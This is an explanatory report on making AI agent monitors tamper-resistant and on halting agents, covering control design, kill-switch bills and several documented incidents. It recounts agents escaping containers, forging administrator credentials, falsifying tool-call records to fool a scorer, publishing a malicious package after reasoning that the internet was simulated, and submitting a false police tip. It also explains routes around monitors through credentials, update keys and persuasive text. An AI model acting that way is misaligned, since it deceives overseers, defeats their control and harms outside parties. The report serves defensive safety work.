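If a monitor had been running on that service, an agent with administrator access might have been able to change the monitor's rules without finding a flaw in it. The company can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own short-lived credential and accepting changes to the monitor only from a network that no agent can reach.

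The company also has to look for less obvious credentials. For example, an assistant that reads the company's mail may be able to use a password-reset message to take over the monitor administrator's account. Even a narrow credential gives little protection if the program that checks it has a flaw, as the package service did.

### Records the agent can falsify

Some agents tried to tamper with the record of their own actions. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In these cases, the transcript showed one command while the agent's machine had run another. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it can't rule out more careful falsification that it missed.

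The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. They put a lot of work into deceiving it, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in METR's transcripts, unless the two organisations are talking about different records. METR adds that the agent's transcript showed the steps it took to set up the falsification, so a monitor that read the whole transcript might have noticed them.

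The safest record comes from a component the agent can't reach, such as a payment gateway that keeps its own count of transfers. The gateway can also copy each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An agent that later took over the gateway could write false entries, but it couldn't erase the true ones already copied.

### Separate hardware and verified software

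On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container, a lightweight sandbox, and take control of the machine underneath. A monitor running as an ordinary program on that machine would have been within their reach, however good its own code was.

Running the monitor on separate hardware, as in NVIDIA's Sentry and the Guillotine design, is the most direct way to keep it out of the agent's reach. But separate hardware doesn't protect the monitor's management account, and the monitor may still rely on information from the agent's side.

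Another approach is to make the trusted software small enough that people can prove it correct. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says for every possible input, not just the inputs somebody has tested. A computer usually checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. seL4 does little more than keep programs apart, share out the processor, and carry messages between programs that have permission to communicate. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code follows its specification. Later proofs showed that a program can't change memory it has no permission to write to. For some processors, the proofs also covered the machine code that runs.

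A company could run the monitor and the agent's software as separate programs on such a kernel. The proof would then rule out attacks in which the agent uses a kernel bug to overwrite the monitor's rules, which is a much stronger result than any number of failed attacks could give.

However, the proof depends on several assumptions:

- The processor and memory work as their makers describe.
- The code that starts the machine sets everything up correctly.
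- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as network cards, can't reach the monitor's part of it.
- Whoever configured the system gave each program the right permissions.

The proof also doesn't show that the monitor's rules are sensible. The monitor is a separate program that needs its own proof, and even a correct monitor can enforce a mistaken rule.

A small calculation shows how much the unproved parts matter. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the probability q of a fault has to cover the whole trusted computing base, and it can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities for the parts:

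q ≤ q(rules) + q(monitor program) + q(kernel) + q(hardware) + q(configuration)

If each of the five parts has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, q is at most 5%. If a proof reduces the kernel's chance from 1% to 0.01%, the limit falls only to 4.01%, because the other four parts are unchanged. A verified kernel is therefore most useful once people have also reduced the risk of faults in the other parts.

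The July attack also shows a limit of this approach. OpenAI had allowed the agents to contact the package service, so a verified kernel would have passed their requests to it. The kernel could have kept the agents from taking over the underlying machine, but not from exploiting a flawed service they had permission to use.

### The update channel

Even a monitor that doesn't learn needs changes when the company hires new suppliers, raises the cap, or finds a fault. The company also has to update the software the monitor runs on, or an agent can use publicly known flaws, like the one in the Linux kernel. Whoever controls these updates can control the monitor without attacking it while it runs.

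The usual protection is a digital signature. The people who approve an update use a secret key to produce a short code that matches that exact file. The monitor holds a second, public key, which can check the code but can't create one. An update would go through the following steps:

- Someone proposes a change, such as a new supplier for the approved list.
- Other people review it and test the new version.
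- They sign it on a machine that no agent can reach.
- The monitor checks the signature, and also checks that the version number is higher than the current one. Without the second check, someone could reinstall an old version that had a valid signature and a known fault.

If the agent changes even one character of the file after the signing, the signature no longer matches and the monitor refuses the update.

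A signature shows only that somebody with the key signed the file. The July agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials. Agents in a later test found leftover key material, made a new credential, and regained administrator access because the service couldn't distinguish the forgery from a real credential. A stolen update key would cause the same problem, though OpenAI doesn't describe the agents' actions as an attack on software updates. The company can keep the update key in a device that signs files without revealing the key, and require two people to approve each signature.

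In another episode, which came closer to an attack on updates, agents replaced the content that the package service stored under the name of a trusted piece of software. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement. If a monitor fetched its updates from such a service by name alone, it could install an agent's version. Checking a signature on the content would prevent this, as long as the agents didn't also have the signing key.

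Signatures don't protect against a bad update that people approve. A reviewer might miss a mistake, or approve a new supplier because of a forged invoice. If the assistant prepares the list of new suppliers, the reviewer has to check the names against something other than the assistant's summary. Updates to a learned monitor are even harder to review. Reviewers can test the new weights and confirm that nobody has changed the file since the tests, but they can't read the weights to find out which decisions will be different.

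### When the text itself influences the monitor

An agent can influence a learned monitor through the text the monitor reads, even if the monitor runs on separate hardware, with signed updates and no open route around it. Rule-based monitors have a narrower version of this weakness. Kekatos and colleagues found it with their list of known payees, and fixed their rule with a trusted lookup. A language model that reads free text has no equally simple fix, because any sentence might affect its decision.

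The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed in July that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they didn't need to break out of anything to get online.

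In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems ran it. The model reasoned early on that publishing it would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it was using must be a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted such reasoning and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.

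In September, after more tests and the discovery of a fourth case, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then tested its monitors on the recorded incidents. One group of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught the other cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that no real system was at risk. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, one monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

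This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to deceive its monitor. In these cases, the model gave a bad argument for continuing and the monitor accepted it, as Anthropic's own staff had largely done in July. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

One remedy is to hide the agent's reasoning from the monitor, but Apollo Research found that its judges did worse without the agent's messages. The company could instead run the judge twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and block the action if either run flags it. This would prevent a persuasive argument from overriding a flag, but it would also block more harmless actions.

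Simple rules have an advantage here. A rule that allowed connections only to the test's own machines would have blocked the upload to PyPI whether or not the internet was simulated, and no argument by the model could have changed that. Learned monitors also did well in some of Anthropic's tests. The company reports that its new monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught these behaviours. Its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

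### Was a monitor in the way?

In October, Anthropic disclosed further, less serious incidents. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic took about two months to notice. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. Models also got around some restrictions on what they could access. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, and that Anthropic has since cut some of its models' internet access during testing.

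A rule-based monitor could have stopped the false tip without recognising that it was false, by blocking every form that the test didn't require. The gap came from listing what the model must not do instead of what it was allowed to do.

Not all unauthorised actions by agents result from failed isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access.

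In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run also got past network filtering. This case provides evidence about isolation, but little about a monitor that checks each action.

| Case | Controls on the agent | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Network limits and security alerts, but no check on each action | Isolation, then people's judgement of an alert |
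| Anthropic's four security tests | Usual classifiers and monitoring absent | Configuration, then the models' judgement |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Usual cyber safeguards off, internet access allowed | The model's judgement |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Network filtering | Isolation |
| Anthropic's October disclosures | Written instructions and limits on access | Gaps in the instructions and the limits |

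In two of Anthropic's cases, the recipient's own checks worked. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, though by then the 15 systems had run it. The Philadelphia police's spam filter caught the false tip before it reached an investigator. Few monitors are as independent as these checks, because the checks belonged to organisations that had nothing to do with the agent.

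### What the incidents can't show

No agent in these cases is known to have defeated a working monitor that could block each of its actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran several of the tests with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. The incidents are good evidence that isolation can fail and that agents will use the gaps, but much weaker evidence about how well a monitor would have resisted the same agents.

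The companies say their monitors would have helped. OpenAI reports that the model that reviews risky tool calls in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the companies ran these tests on recorded behaviour, already knowing what had happened, and the agents couldn't respond to the monitor. In a live run, 1,200 agents sharing their discoveries might have found a way past it. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the safeguards were effective.

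The published cases are also a biased sample, because blocked attempts rarely become news and undetected attacks can't be reported. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one of its four incidents. A second review covered about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Such a list can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. If five attacks got past a monitor, its miss rate could be 50% (out of ten attempts) or 0.05% (out of 10,000).

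### Evidence that would settle the question

Companies should first publish the missing figures needed to calculate how often monitors fail, including how many actions their monitors checked, how many attempts to bypass or change a monitor they blocked, and how many they discovered only later. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Those logs would be far more useful for judging monitors if they included blocked attempts.

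The second is a test in which outside researchers who know how the monitor works have weeks to attack a complete system with the monitor on. To measure each demand separately, they could plant a harmless target for each one, such as a dummy rule that agents should never be able to change, a spare administrator account, or a second route to a fake bank. Some tasks should be impossible, because in July impossible tasks put the most pressure on the boundary.

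Tests should also have the agents work in groups. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* bases this recommendation on the attack on Hugging Face, where testing agents one at a time would have missed what they could do together.

A clean result would need many trials. If nobody breaches a monitor in n independent trials, the highest breach rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

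(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials and no breach, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true breach rate was below about 0.1%. But that calculation assumes the trials are independent, and they aren't when agents share their discoveries. In July, one agent's success quickly became available to hundreds of others, so 1,200 agents on the same message board should probably count as one trial.

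The researchers could then compare a rule-based monitor with a learned one, running each on the agent's machine and on separate hardware. If nearly all the breaches came through routes, credentials and updates, the choice between the two monitors would matter less than the engineering around them. If separate hardware stopped most breaches of the rule-based monitor but not of the learned one, the likely reason would be the text that the learned monitor reads. That would be strong evidence for letting the learned monitor add refusals but never remove them.

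## Can it stop an agent in time, and who decides?

A monitor that no agent can tamper with may still act too late. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its agent had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. How much such delays matter depends on what the agent did and when the check ran.

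### Before, alongside and afterwards

If the check runs before the action, the agent has to wait for the verdict. A rule usually takes milliseconds, while a language model may take seconds.

If the monitor checks an action while it is running, the agent doesn't have to wait, but the monitor can stop only what remains when the check finishes. Suppose an agent starts copying 20,000 customer files to an outside server at 100 files a second. If the check takes three seconds, 300 files are copied and the monitor can block the other 19,700. A single email will usually be sent before the check finishes.

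A check that runs after the agent has finished doesn't delay it and can use the whole session as evidence. But it can only prevent the same thing from happening again and help people repair the damage.

| When the check runs | Delay for the agent | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The full length of the check | All of it |
| Alongside | Little or none | The rest of a long action, and later steps |
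| Afterwards | None | Repetition, and whatever people can undo |

A monitor can reliably stop an irreversible action, such as emailing a passport number to a stranger, only by checking it beforehand. A check that runs alongside the action might finish in time by luck, but the company can guarantee that only by holding the email until the check finishes, which makes it a check beforehand.

The company can sometimes delay an action without slowing the assistant much. If the assistant doesn't need a reply to continue, the mail server can hold every message to a new address for ten minutes, which gives a slow judge or a person time to read it.

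Google DeepMind's plan for the agents it uses internally divides actions in much the same way. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the company can review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and fix problems soon after they occur, but must block particularly high-risk actions before they happen. Someone therefore has to sort the actions in advance, and the same action can belong in either group. For example, deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup.

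### How long people took to notice

The agent that sent the false tip was running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* says the agent was meant to perform example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a form for tips about a murder. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September. Anthropic told the police nine days after the discovery, and they called the delay unacceptable.

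In its report of 9 October, Anthropic wrote that this case and similar ones had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That is probably true of the tip, but because the Philadelphia police's spam filter caught it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a case that took longer to discover, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January and Anthropic found out in August. The company had a record of what happened for about seven months but couldn't act on it until someone read it.

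These delays are a poor measure of how fast a monitor can be. The two Anthropic cases happened in automated testing, and people found them by going back through old transcripts. The delays show how long an organisation can take to look when nothing forces it to. Engadget reports that Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically. US officials said on 9 October that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents. That rule could shorten the nine-day delay, but it would not affect the 72-day delay.

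For harm that builds up steadily, a simple formula shows what a delay costs:

harm before the halt = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to halt)

If a faulty agent sends ten harmful emails a minute and people take two hours to notice and stop it, it will send 1,200 emails. Cutting that time to 30 minutes reduces the number to 300.

### The big red button

The idea of an emergency button for AI attracted attention in 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) were willing to assume such methods work, but objected that a button does nothing until somebody knows it is time to press it. The proposals didn't specify how people would detect a violation, what level of risk would justify a shutdown, or how much damage would have happened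 by then.

They also pointed out that many harms never look like an emergency. Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests for years, and the remedy was not an emergency stop button but finding and correcting that particular flaw.

Their alternative was an "ethical core", a layer beneath the AI's software that keeps testing the AI in simulated situations and compares its decisions with principles it can't change. The AI must not be able to tell the simulation from the real world, which looks difficult to ensure now that models speculate about whether their surroundings are real, as Claude Mythos 5 did before it published its malicious package. Simulated tests also don't check the email the assistant is about to send. But Arnold and Scheutz were right that detection is the harder part, and they kept the button as one form of backup.

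Manheim (2018) argues in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* that people use automated systems largely because they are fast and cheap, so requiring a human to approve every decision often removes the reason for using them. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each step of a 1,000-step task, the checking takes more than eight hours.

His answer was to let people set limits in advance and let machines enforce them. He described three kinds:

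- A provable envelope keeps the system within limits that guarantee safety. A self-driving car, for example, must stay far enough behind the next car to stop even if that car brakes as hard as is physically possible. This requires a good model of how the system and its surroundings behave.
- A circuit breaker halts the system when some number gets too large, as stock exchanges do when prices move too far. Nobody needs to know why the number is large, but the guarantee is much weaker.
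- A dynamic envelope changes with circumstances. Software looks for unusual behaviour and pauses the system when it finds some, and people adjust the limits at their own pace.

Manheim knew of no system of the third kind at the time, and he called this kind a stopgap. The assistant's daily payment cap resembles his circuit breaker. The company could add another that halts the assistant when it tries to email a 21st new address within an hour. The faulty agent that sent 1,200 emails would then stop after 20, if they all went to new addresses, and a person could investigate without hurrying.

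The limit is a good reply to both 2018 arguments because it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. But it only caps the harm. Each of the first 20 emails could contain a passport number, so limiting the number of emails doesn't replace checking their content.

Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure, when a monitor flags dangerous behaviour, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. For severe cases, OpenAI wants the shutdown to be automatic, which makes sense because an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes.

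### What a halt must cover

Stopping the model does not stop everything it has started.

| What may carry on | Example | What the halt must do |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | A script keeps copying files | Stop every program the agent started |
| Queued jobs | The bank will make a payment at midnight | Cancel the job or hold it for review |
| Credentials | A login stays valid until tomorrow | Revoke it at the service that accepts it |
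| Copies | The same agent is running on a second server | Find and stop every copy |
| Other agents | A second assistant has taken over half the task | Halt that assistant too |

According to Axios, advanced AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit claims that a stop order stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it.

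The company should probably block outgoing requests and revoke credentials first, because it can do both without knowing where every program is running. It can then look for the programs, the queued jobs and the copies. The people who clean up need separate credentials, or the halt will lock them out too.

Some credentials can't be revoked instantly, which is another reason to make them short-lived, as a security specialist recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If each credential expires after 15 minutes and the agent can't renew it, a forgotten copy of the agent will lose that access within that time. The copy could still do harm before then, or through a service that needs no login.

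A developer can stop serving a model from its own computers, but it can't switch off copies on other people's machines if it has published the model's weights. Another specialist in IT Brew's article compares a universal off switch to shutting down the internet globally, and advises companies to focus on the agents they control.

### Stopping halfway

Halting an agent can cause harm. Suppose the assistant is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each record from the old one as it goes. If the monitor halts it halfway, each database contains half of the customers, and phone staff who use only one database can't find the other half.

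It is safer to copy all the records first, check the copy, switch the staff to the new database in a single step, and only then delete the old one. The staff then have a working database whether the agent is halted before the switch or after it. Engineers can often reorder tasks in this way so that it is safe to stop at almost any point.

Payments need a slightly different method, because the bank and the company's accounts are separate systems. Before paying the plumber, the assistant's software can record that it is about to send 200 under reference number 17. After the payment, it marks the entry as complete. If a halt leaves the entry incomplete, someone can ask the bank whether payment 17 went through instead of guessing whether to pay again.

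Other tasks must continue even when the agent is stopped. If an agent controls the temperature of a cold store, switching it off may spoil the food. In the safe state, a simple thermostat or a person takes control instead, much like the fallback in a Simplex system. An older version of the agent could also take over, provided it doesn't have the same fault.

To choose a safe state, engineers can ask what will happen over the next hour, day and week if nobody does anything. An unpaid invoice is harmless for a day but may lead to a late fee after a month, so engineers must also decide who takes over and by when. If they can't find a state in which a halted task stays harmless for long enough, they should not give the task to an agent without a tested replacement.

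### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test all of this with a stand-down drill. Homeland Security News Wire describes the drill as a check that an agent told to stop has ceased all activity and can no longer access any system. It argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

The drill should check the bank, the mail server and the file store to see whether the agent has stopped, rather than rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. A model can agree to stop while the software that connects it to its tools keeps working, so its agreement is not enough to pass.

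Drills should include every agent in a team, because a drill on one agent may seem to succeed while another continues half of the first one's task.

A realistic drill would come without warning, in the middle of a task, on a copy of the company's systems. The testers could leave a job in the queue and a spare credential in a file, then order the agent to stop and measure how long it takes until its last action takes effect. They could also check whether the half-finished work ended up in the planned safe state, and whether the staff could restart it without repeating completed steps. Because the agents' tools change often, the testers would have to repeat the drill after every important change.

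### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen think companies lack the infrastructure to do this for large numbers of agents. Agents can also do more than they used to. The share of their tools that take action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

One example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If the bank records every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the records becomes impractical. Even if the bank is willing to pay for this, other companies hold some of the data and don't share it.

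Computer security has a similar problem with network traffic, and one solution is to record only a sample, such as one data packet in 1,000. This can reveal a pattern that repeats. If an agent does the same harmful thing 1,000 times and each instance has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of entering the sample, the chance of recording at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Sampling has only a 0.1% chance of catching a single harmful email. A company can learn about its agents from a sample of their actions, but a blocking monitor has to check every action that could do irreversible harm.

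The check itself can add little to the cost of running a model, though. Anthropic's classifiers for a model's outputs once added about 23%. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company reduced this to about 1% by lightly checking all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small part that looks risky.

Human attention is harder to save. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of security operations centre staff suffer from burnout, and many of the alerts they read are false. False alarms about agents would add to this load, and judging them may take specialist knowledge. For example, when a monitor flags an agent's decision about a bank's client, the reviewer has to work out whether the decision was reasonable or discriminatory.

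One recommendation is that companies monitor each agent according to its risk, because an agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible, but a company has to assess risk by what the agent can access as well as by its job. A meeting assistant that can also send email belongs with the higher-risk agents.

### DeepMind's plan for its own agents

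Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, published in June 2026, treats the company's own agents like employees who might turn against it and adds other AI systems to supervise them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes three levels of response: delayed alerts, limits on access, and the ability to shut an agent down. The level rises with the harm a model could do.

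Shah and Flynn write that a prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact and passed suspicious ones to people. Most of the flagged events happened because the agent had misunderstood something or been too eager to finish the job, not because it was hostile. Blocking still matters in these cases, because an overeager agent can also delete the only copy of a file. DeepMind used the results to build a live monitor for another of its agents, Gemini Spark. The monitor lets staff respond at once to problems such as accidental deletion.

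The company measures coverage (the share of activity it monitors), recall (the share of bad behaviour its monitors catch) and time to response. These measures have to be good together. If they are independent, the share of harmful actions that the company stops is roughly

coverage × recall × share of responses that arrive in time

With hypothetical figures of 95%, 80% and 50%, the product is only 38%, even though the first two are fairly high. Shah and Flynn don't publish DeepMind's actual figures.

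Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, quotes Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, as saying the work is "pretty far underway" and partly in production. Flynn also wants permissions that change with the task, so an agent might open a database for one job and lose that access minutes later. DeepMind labels the plan version 0.1, and Srikumar and Nguyen note the company's warning that containing and overseeing agents will become increasingly costly. Smaller companies will probably struggle more with this than one with Google's resources.

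### Who holds the power to stop

Four parties could have the power to stop an agent: the user, whoever deploys the agent, the model's developer, and an outside body such as a regulator.

The user knows best what the assistant was supposed to do, but may be asleep when it goes wrong. The deployer controls the bank account and the credentials, so it can stop the assistant without affecting anyone else, but it loses money when work stops. The developer can stop a model for all of its customers at once, but may not know that one customer's agent is running a cold store. A regulator has no sales to protect, but is usually the last to learn about a problem.

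An IT Brew article discusses whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should be able to stop an agent. Both can have a switch, each for the part they control. It is harder to ensure that people will use a switch when doing so is expensive for them.

A monitor needs both technical independence, meaning the agent can't influence it, and organisational independence, meaning the people who run it don't answer to those who benefit when the agent keeps working. Even if a monitor runs on separate hardware that no agent can reach, a manager with a deadline can still raise its threshold for blocking actions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's tool detected suspicious activity, but OpenAI's own staff advised that the test could continue.

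Outside investigators, by contrast, have organisational independence but can't block an agent's actions. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate its security incidents for an initial eight weeks, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This gives METR considerable independence, although Anthropic has to agree to any extension. But METR is examining what has already happened.

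Manheim suggested a way to combine the two. An industry group or a regulator could set the limits instead of the organization that runs the agents. A slow outside body is much better suited to this than to operating an emergency button, because it can decide on a limit months in advance and leave enforcement to a machine.

### Off-switch law

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on switching off AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a kill-switch requirement for developers of the most powerful systems.

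The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. It would apply only if the company also offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

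After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

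Lieu says the power is for a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but under the text the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". The Secretary can still act before anyone suffers damage, because an incident can consist of an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, resisting a shutdown, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. But events in "structured testing" don't count, and lawyers could argue about whether that exempts agents that leave a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did.

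The bill has not become law. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. IT Brew's article, published after NVIDIA launched Sentry on 28 September, still describes both bills as proposals.

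The European Union has passed its AI Act, but Article 14, the relevant part, doesn't apply yet. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The developer builds in the means of oversight, and the deployer chooses who uses them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

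The American bill lets the developer and the government stop a model everywhere, while Article 14 lets someone close to the task stop it. Neither requires a monitor that checks each action in advance, so a company could comply with both and still fail to stop the email with the passport number.

### Disrupted services and misuse

A common objection to these switches is that turning off a model could disrupt hospitals, banks and other services that have come to depend on it. Lieu replies that the response would be graduated, with a shutdown only if milder measures wouldn't work. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving a service to a backup. But a service can move to a backup only if someone has already built and tested one, and slowing an agent down doesn't help if its next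 action is irreversible.

The other objection is that someone might misuse the switch. An attacker who steals access to it can shut down a service without getting past any other defence. A government could also use it to punish a company it dislikes. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions.

The bill contains some protection against this. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, and the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and can also go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force during reconsideration, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. A company that was wrongly shut down might therefore wait a week only to be refused, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The sponsors have a reason for keeping the order in force,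 because a dangerous system shouldn't keep running during a legal dispute. A fairer compromise might keep the narrowest effective restriction in force and require a quick decision by someone other than the official who gave the order.

### What would settle the dispute

For every serious incident, companies should publish when the harmful behaviour began, when someone noticed it, when its last effect stopped, and when the affected people heard about it. The figures should also include attempts that a monitor blocked.

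Researchers could also run unannounced drills with teams of agents on realistic copies of company systems. They would plant both reversible and irreversible harmful actions, then compare checks made before, during and after each action. In some drills a person would decide whether to stop the agents, and in others automatic limits would step in before a person did. Researchers would also have to measure how much work false alarms interrupted and how much damage came from halting tasks halfway.

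Researchers could test who should decide when to stop an agent by giving the same evidence to a deployer's staff, a developer's staff and an outside team, with realistic downsides to stopping. If the companies' own staff waited much longer than the outsiders to halt a harmful agent, that would be good evidence for organisational independence. If the outsiders were no faster but halted many more harmless agents, it would be better to have them set the limits in advance and let the deployer decide when to stop the agent.
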